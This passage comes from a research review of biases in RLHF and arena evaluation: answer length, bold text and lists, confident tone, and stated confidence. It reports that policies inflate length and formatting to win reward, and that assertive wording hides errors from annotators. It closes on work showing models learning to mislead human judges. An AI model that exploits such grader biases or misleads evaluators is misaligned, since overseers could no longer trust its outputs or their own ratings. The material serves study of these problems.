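On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came with longer answers. Only 2.0% of it occurred within length bins, but that figure is uncertain because training changed the lengths so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after. A second run, with three times the penalty for drifting from the starting model, kept the lengths closer together, and 15.1% of its gain was within bins. On Stack, more of the gain was within bins, perhaps because answers were already near the maximum length or because other features matter more in technical answers.

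This method counts everything that comes with extra length as a length effect. If a policy adds a useful example to each answer, and the example moves the answer into a longer bin, the method counts the higher score as a gain from length, even if an annotator would have been right to reward the example. The results show how the policy gained reward, but not whether its answers improved.

### Training on length alone

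The researchers then removed the reward model and rewarded length directly:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length on WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of content. Training still applied the usual penalty when the policy drifted from the starting model. For comparison, the researchers also trained without that penalty and, separately, took the longest of eight answers from the untrained model.

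They used AlpacaFarm, a system in which OpenAI models imitate human annotators, to compare the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the starting model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
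| Length reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of preference labels. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may have been biased toward long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the results in the table. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers were longer on average than those from the policy trained for length, yet they did much worse.

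The drift penalty may explain this. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that must write more without drifting far has to add text that is likely under that model, such as further description. Length training may therefore bring out content the model could already produce. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. The experiment raises doubts about what the learned rewards added in these settings, but no human judged the trained models, so it can't show that people would have been equally happy with both policies.

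### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues first tried to keep answers from growing longer during reinforcement learning. They raised the drift penalty, rescaled the rewards, left very long answers out of training, and subtracted points for length. On WebGPT, the methods that worked cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But answers always stayed longer than the starting model's, and reward was always lower than with standard training. On Stack and RLCD, the simulated annotators preferred the standard policy every time. Leaving out long answers and subtracting points for length each worked in only one of the three settings, and elsewhere reward did not improve.

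They had one clear success when they changed the preference data, which shows that RLHF doesn't always have to make answers longer. They removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, however large the difference in length, then trained new reward models. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat the standard policy's in 57% of simulated comparisons.

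The same treatment failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, perhaps because there was little else for it to learn. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the labels were balanced, and the policy lost to the standard one.

Another method added pairs that ranked even a rejected answer to the right prompt above a good answer to a different prompt, so the reward model had to account for relevance. This roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.35, and slightly raised accuracy. The trained policy did better than the standard one on Stack, about equally well on WebGPT and worse on RLCD. Training only on pairs that were difficult for an earlier reward model reduced accuracy in all three settings. No method worked in every setting, and the effects of later length penalties and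 corrected rewards depend heavily on what else changes when length is no longer rewarded.

### What later work adds

How much answers lengthen varies widely between models. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, PPO on Anthropic's data lengthened BLOOMZ's answers by only 2%, LLaMA's by 7% and Alpaca's by 34%. Yet the reward model built from BLOOMZ had the strongest correlation with length, and the one built from Alpaca had the weakest. A correlation measured on existing answers is therefore a poor predictor of how much a policy will lengthen its answers. Part of the reason may be that some models can more easily produce a longer answer that still reads well.

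The drift penalty also affects length. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries averaged 51 words or tokens with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 picked the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

DPO has this problem too. Lamparth and colleagues describe experiments by Park and colleagues (2024) in which the score implied by a DPO policy correlated only weakly with length on the original preference data, but substantially on answers the trained policy wrote itself. A developer who checked only the original data would have missed the stronger correlation. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after DPO, and found that the improvement shrank but did not vanish when GPT-4 judged them against reference answers of similar length. By GPT-4's ratings, then, DPO had improved something besides length. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalised fine-tuning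 and found that the fine-tuned model's replies were about a third longer than the baseline's.

Replacing preference labels with rubrics may not help either. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on rubric scores and found that its answers also grew longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and longer answers included more of them. On a seven-point scale, judges who did not see the rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a model can add real content to its answers and still make them worse.

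## Formatting: lists, headers, bold text and emojis

Longer answers tend to contain more lists, headers and bold text, so a dataset that favours one of these traits often favours the others too. Chat models produce this formatting with Markdown, a notation in which symbols such as asterisks and hash signs make the chat window display bold text or a header. Much of the evidence about how people respond to formatting comes from arenas, websites where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The operators rank the models by these votes, so a model that formats heavily may rank higher than it would on content alone.

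### Adjusting a ranking for style

An arena ranking usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength for each model instead of one score for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for visible differences between the two answers, a method known as style control. LMSYS is the research group that created Chatbot Arena. The regression is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

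where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), each β is a model's strength, and the four z terms are the differences between the answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each γ is the weight of one trait. The fit estimates all the strengths and weights together, from all the votes. For length, the difference starts as a ratio:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a ratio of only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The last step rescales the ratio so that 1 means one standard deviation across all votes.

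Suppose the long, wrong answer about leap years has 350 tokens and the short, correct one has 50. The ratio is 300/400, or 0.75. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the long answer is 2.5 standard deviations ahead. It also has a header, a list and bold text, while the short answer has none, so each of those ratios is 1, the highest possible. If their standard deviations are all 0.5, it is 2 standard deviations ahead on each. With the weights that LMSYS estimated in 2024, the style terms add up to

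2.5 × 0.249 + 2 × (0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019) = 0.77

If the two models are equally strong, the long answer should win about 68% of the time. A vote for it is therefore weaker evidence that its model is better, and raises the model's estimated strength less than it would without style control. A vote for the short answer raises its model's estimate more. But the wrong answer still raises its model's estimate when it wins, because the regression doesn't include accuracy.

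LMSYS built on length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 picks a model's answers over those of a reference model. The length-controlled version fits a regression to GPT-4's choices and reports the predicted win rate for answers of equal length, but it doesn't adjust for formatting. The regression uses the difference in length instead of a ratio, and flattens very large differences.

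In the 2024 analysis of Chatbot Arena, length had by far the largest weight.

| Traits in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For an answer one standard deviation higher in lists, the odds are 3% higher. The weight of lists falls by 72% when length is added to the regression, because lists are more common in long answers and the regression attributes most of the association they share to length. LMSYS did not publish confidence intervals for these weights.

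Formatting still affected the ranking. The table shows where five models ranked with different adjustments (models can share a rank).

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

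Adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone did. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational, so the weights don't measure the effect of adding a list to an answer. It said it wanted to run randomised trials.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections unrelated to style, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. They apply to votes that Arena collects by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage models have when they come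 from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

### French voters and bold text

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied style control to 137,113 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning increase when it is one standard deviation ahead on each trait. The last column also adjusts for length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure, and uses about 127,000 of the votes.

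| Trait | On its own | With other formatting | 95% interval | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% to 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 3.0% to 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 4.5% to 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 1.5% to 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | −0.8% to 4.5% | 2.4% |

The interval for code blocks includes zero, and the 1.7% for lists in the last column isn't statistically significant. Bold text is the most consistent formatting trait, ahead of length, which raised the odds by 8.3% in the full regression. These figures can't be compared directly with Chatbot Arena's weights, because the French study standardised the plain difference in counts instead of the ratio.

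Varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than any kind of formatting was. An answer had 16.8% higher odds of winning if its average share of distinct words per 50-word stretch was one standard deviation above its competitor's. Voters can see bold text at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary.

The average for code blocks hides differences between tasks. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of being preferred on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests, which is how sensible voters would behave. However, the researchers sorted the prompts with keyword rules they had not validated.

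Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. Without the adjustment for length and language, it raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after one prompt and by 7.4% when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on formatting once they have seen more responses from each model. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes probably differ in other ways.

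On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. If formatting only distracted voters from quality, style control should bring the ranking closer to capability test results. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven benchmarks and found no improvement. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though every interval for the change included zero.

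One possible reason is that better models also format more. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headers correlated at 0.60 with its unadjusted rating, so style control may remove some credit for quality. The benchmark check is limited, though, because it covered at most 38 models, and the comparison with the Epoch index included neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508. The benchmarks also weren't designed to test whether a layout helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

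### Conference visitors and researchers

For *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model. People compared the resulting models online and at a language modelling conference in San Francisco. The agents then used the votes to train their models further, and people voted again. Huang and colleagues calculated style differences as ratios, as LMSYS did, so the weights are easier to compare. The brackets give 95% intervals.

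| Trait | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first stage | RSI Arena, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Lists are the only trait whose interval excludes zero in both stages, and their weight is several times the one from Chatbot Arena. That comparison is loose, because the voters, models and prompts all differed, and one standard deviation is a different amount of formatting in each set of votes. Bold text had a clear positive weight in the first stage and no clear one in the second, but the intervals overlap and the two fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so the difference could be chance.

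RSI Arena also shows that a ranking adjusted for style can differ from what people choose. In the second stage, NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model rated well above the model that GPT-6 Astra had trained (1,134 against 1,041). Style control estimates how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting, and with it the two models were about level (1,054 and 1,061). Yet when Huang and colleagues collected extra votes between the leading models, people preferred NVIDIA's answer in 39 of 65 comparisons and the other model's in 18. The unadjusted ratings are better for predicting which model users will pick.

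In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to questions about scientific literature. They removed formatting before the voting by telling the models to write plain text and having another model clean up the answers, so the study has no weights for lists or bold text. Length had a weight of 0.141, compared with about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. Experts may be less impressed by length, but the difference could also come from the kind of question or the missing formatting.

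Citations can act as a surface trait too. In Search Arena, which tests models that search the web and has a more general audience than SciArena, citations that supported the text had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. In SciArena, supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradictory ones had −0.154. This suggests that the researchers who voted in SciArena often checked whether a citation was relevant, or at least noticed when it wasn't. A language model classified the citations, so some may be misclassified.

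In a study by Zhao and colleagues, experts who judged pairs again after at least two weeks repeated 94% of their choices, while a second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first on 82%. Some of the disagreement between experts therefore probably came from settled differences in standards rather than unstable choices.

### What automated judges prefer

Arena votes can't isolate the effect of formatting, because the two answers also differ in content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect for automated judges in *From Lists to Emojis*. They studied length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". This is a different team from those behind *Diverging Preferences* and *RubricBench*.

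Their only evidence about people comes from comparing preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. People tended to prefer longer answers and those with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but showed no preference for emojis or links. In datasets labelled by GPT-4, most of these preferences were stronger, and GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links. The preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately and a program then averaged the scores. Using separate criteria may have reduced the effect of layout on GPT-4's scores.

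The researchers then made counterfactual pairs by taking answers that contained a trait and removing it, changing as little else as possible. They made 200 pairs for each trait except length. No people judged these pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and three reward models preferred the version with the trait, with ties counted as half.

| Trait | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
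|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 71–76% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27.0% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative opening | 88.8% | 59.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

GPT-4's result for lists is a range because the paper gives two conflicting figures. With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference could easily score between 43% and 57%, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis are consistent with no preference.

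All four judges preferred bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. GPT-4 usually chose the version with emojis, while FsfairX, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, usually chose the one without. Training a policy against FsfairX would therefore do little to encourage emojis, and GPT-4 might rate the policy's responses lower for lacking them. Neither model's choices are reliable evidence of what people want.

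These percentages measure how consistently a judge prefers a trait, not how strongly. A reward model that always added 0.01 points for bold text would choose the bold version every time, but the bonus would almost never outweigh a real difference in quality. GPT-4 could declare a tie, and did on 19% of the bold pairs.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text was weaker than the original's, but its preference for lists was stronger. Correcting some biases can evidently leave others in place or make them worse.

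Formatting can change which of two different answers a judge prefers. In one case, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building and preferred the second. When the researchers added bold text to the first and changed nothing else, GPT-4 preferred the first. They give only two such examples, so we don't know how often this happens.

### From a few hundred pairs to a formatted model

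Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to teach a reward model a preference for formatting. They started with UltraFeedback pairs, removed every pair that contained the formatting trait being tested, and added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the trait and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

| Share of added pairs | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
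|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs at most. The design made the trait easy to learn because only formatting could explain the labels in the added pairs, and no other pair contradicted that pattern. In ordinary preference data, bold text appears in both chosen and rejected answers, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect.

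The researchers next used a reward model with both biases, trained on 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, to select answers or train the model that writes them. In best-of-n selection, as the number of candidates grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Formatting also increased with the number of candidates when the reward model was trained without the added pairs.

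Training had a larger effect. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers once and the reward model ranks them. In iterative DPO, the partly trained model writes new answers for each of three rounds. PPO also scores new answers throughout training. The last two rows show public models that other teams trained from the same starting model, without the planted pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
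|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, biased reward model | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO, biased reward model | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, biased reward model | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Iterative DPO, public model | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO, public model | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Iterative DPO and PPO probably increase formatting more than offline DPO because any bold text the policy adds earns a reward and then appears more often in the next batch of answers. The first round of iterative DPO used a third as many prompts as offline DPO but produced a similar amount of formatting.

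One of the public models used bold text far more often than any model trained on the deliberately biased rewards, which suggests that biased pairs don't have to be planted to get this result. The comparison isn't exact, because the public models' reward models were trained on larger datasets.

The models improved in other ways despite the extra formatting. After three rounds of iterative DPO, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and the win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. However, AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4, favors bold text and lists, so some of that gain may come from formatting effects that the length adjustment doesn't remove.

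Deleting the formatted pairs removed 57% of the training data, and the resulting reward model chose the better answer less often on RewardBench. The researchers got better results by training the reward model to split its score into one part for quality and another that tracks formatting. Preference for bold text then fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, while accuracy stayed close to the original level. They did not report training a policy with this reward.

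### The Llama 4 Maverick submission

Arenas give developers a reason to train for votes. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that rankings may reward more conspicuous presentation if they influence development. In April 2025, Arena had to explain why the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released to the public. Arena's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces in part, describes the submitted version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and says that Meta should have made this clearer. In Arena's view, Meta's interpretation of the submission policy didn't match what Arena expects of developers.

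Tuning a model for votes could mean making its answers more useful rather than adding formatting. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that outsiders could judge for themselves. It also added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

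## Confidence: assertive answers and missed errors

An assertive tone can convince an annotator that a wrong answer is correct, and the annotator will then rate it as accurate even when asked about accuracy separately. Separate accuracy ratings therefore offer less protection against tone than against a taste for layout, since someone who chooses a bulleted list may know that it contains a mistake and will report it if asked. Length and formatting sometimes mislead annotators about accuracy too, as when one picked the wrong leap-year answer because it looked researched. But tone is especially likely to do so because people routinely use it to signal how sure they are.

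### Tone, stated confidence and calibration

"Confidence" can mean how assertively an answer is worded or a number that the model attaches to it. On a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness, readers might rate "1900 was a leap year" at 9 and "1900 may have been a leap year, but I'm not sure" at 3, although 1900 was not a leap year.

A stated probability is a number the model gives for its confidence, as in "I'm 90% sure that 1900 was a leap year". Calibration is how closely such numbers match how often the model is right, which takes many answers to measure. A model that states 90% on 100 answers and gets 60 of them right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If the same model states 50% on another 100 answers and gets 45 right, the gaps are 0.30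 and 0.05 and the ECE is 0.175. A low ECE doesn't mean a model is accurate, since one that states 50% on every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

Models also have an internal certainty, the probability they assign to an answer, which users don't normally see. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared this certainty with how assertive people found explanations of whether political statements were true. The two correlated only weakly. A model that is 55% certain may therefore sound much like one that is 95% certain, so tone is a poor guide for annotators judging what a model knows. However, the researchers had to estimate internal certainty, and they tested only this one kind of task.

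### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the main experiment on tone and human labels in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They first asked which errors an overall quality score reflects. They collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets.

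One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten kinds of error:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency, meaning that the answer misrepresents information in the request
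- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score, using a lasso regression, which drops predictors that contribute little. It kept six of the ten error types. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. They note that the four dropped types were also the rarest, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to them.

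The small effect of factual errors could mean that people noticed them and didn't much care, or that they didn't notice. The regression can't separate these explanations, because crowdworkers also labeled which answers contained errors. They agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. In a later check, described below, the researchers found that crowdworkers missed most factual errors.

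### The halo effect

Some of the answers shown to annotators were responses to a different prompt. For example, a correct recipe for sloe gin could appear under a question about how to clean a car. The recipe would be irrelevant but still factually accurate. Annotators had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

Annotators nevertheless marked the mismatched answers more often for factual errors and for self-contradiction. They didn't mark these answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting. This is evidence of the halo effect, which may also affect HelpSteer2. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators' first impressions caused it. Some annotators may instead have misunderstood the instruction and marked the recipe as "incorrect" because it didn't answer the question.

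Asking annotators to check an answer for errors first also seems to make errors count for more in their overall scores. Those scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than scores from annotators who hadn't seen the list of errors. But asking first can only help with errors that annotators find.

### Changing the tone

For the second experiment, the researchers added instructions, hidden from the annotators, to the prompts. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the subject, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for complex, technical language. The experiment covered 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of them personally to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

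| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in the assertive answers. If every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught more than half of the factual errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary answers and less than a tenth in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on factual errors. Crowdworkers reported them at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, while the researchers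 found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

The exact effect sizes are uncertain. With 300 answers spread over five conditions, each percentage is based on at most about 60 answers, so 24.6% corresponds to about 14 wrong answers. The researchers were also checking their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

The hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the model refused 24% of the time instead of 3.5%. Comparing crowdworkers with researchers on the same kind of answer controls for the number of errors but not for how hard they were to spot. An answer written in an expert's voice may contain subtler mistakes. A cleaner test would keep every claim the same and change only phrases such as "I think" and "certainly".

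A third group of annotators rated the answers for assertiveness and complexity. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is unclear, because people may like assertive answers or may hear good answers as assertive. The annotators were answering the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", which adds to the problem, since an answer can be persuasive because it is good.

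The researchers also examined whether training affects assertiveness. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. High ratings therefore don't require an especially assertive tone. The two models differ in size, data and training method, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current systems.

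### The penalty for hedging

Annotators could encourage overconfidence either by rewarding strong claims or by marking down doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence only that they mark down doubt. They searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT and Anthropic's early data, for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "maybe". Both were more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47% for hedges, and 2.95% against 2.72% for emphatic phrases).

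Answers with a hedge were chosen about 47% of the time, and answers with an emphatic phrase about 48%. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones, which had neither kind of phrase. These differences are small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all the labels are human choices.

The penalty may also be partly deserved. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the hedged answers in the preference data were also worse on average, annotators had a good reason to reject them. But 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong, so emphasis was a poor guide to accuracy.

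A reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging much more heavily. The researchers had it score answers about capital cities with differently worded openings. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged answers means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 47%, because the answers in the datasets also differ in content. A hedge about a capital city may also look odder than one about a medical diagnosis.

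Chat models changed in the same direction. OpenAI's base and instruction-tuned GPT-3 models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Llama 2 base and chat models differed in the same way. Developers change several things between versions, though, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of preference labels.

People take plain statements as confident, so a model can sound sure simply by leaving out hedges. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capitals, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

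In a longer version of the game, participants saw whole answers and learned after each round whether the system had been right. One group used a system that was emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong, and they made the correct decision in 97% of rounds. Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Their accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, although the system's wording was reliable by then. A group that saw five hedged correct answers instead recovered fully, reaching 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones.

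### Stated confidence in the reward

Reward models also respond to confidence stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added a line stating the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random number from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the benchmark marks the answer as good or bad. When the good answer had low confidence and the bad one high confidence, the models scored the bad one higher much more often than without the numbers.

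Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores like these, so the reward models must have generalised from something else. They may have learned to reward assertive language, or to treat "Confidence: 9" as a high mark for the answer. The effect was weaker when the prompt didn't explain the scale.

Leng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and measured its ECE on six tests. In ordinary PPO, none of the training prompts included a request for a numerical confidence level. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the standard reward model scored the whole response, including the confidence level. The last two columns give results for the researchers' two proposed corrections.

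| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | Corrected reward model | Corrected reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
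| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional exams | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

When the model answered without showing its reasoning, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests after ordinary PPO, although the paper concludes that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. Part of the fall came from better answers. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if stated confidence stays equally high. With Mistral 7B, the ECE rose on five of the six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time.

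Asking for confidence during training harmed calibration more, raising Llama's ECE above its starting level on every test except counting objects. This fits the researchers' explanation, since a bias towards high numbers can only affect training if the model's responses contain numbers. Lamparth and colleagues likewise found that RLHF alone left a model's stated confidence unchanged, though confidence rose when they added a length penalty.

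The first correction retrains the reward model on extra pairs. These teach it to prefer high stated confidence on chosen answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here the reward model scores the answer without the confidence line, and the running average covers recent answers. Suppose the average is 1. With a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8, and one that scores 0 gets −0.8. With a stated confidence of 0.1, the answer that scores 0 would get 0.8.

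Both corrections lowered the ECE on all six tests and changed the model's scores on general benchmarks little. But neither involves checking whether an answer is true. The first relies on preference labels and the second on the reward model's score. If annotators missed an error because the answer sounded authoritative, the corrections could teach the model to state high confidence in that answer.

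### Wrong answers that people approve

A policy can also learn to make errors that are harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

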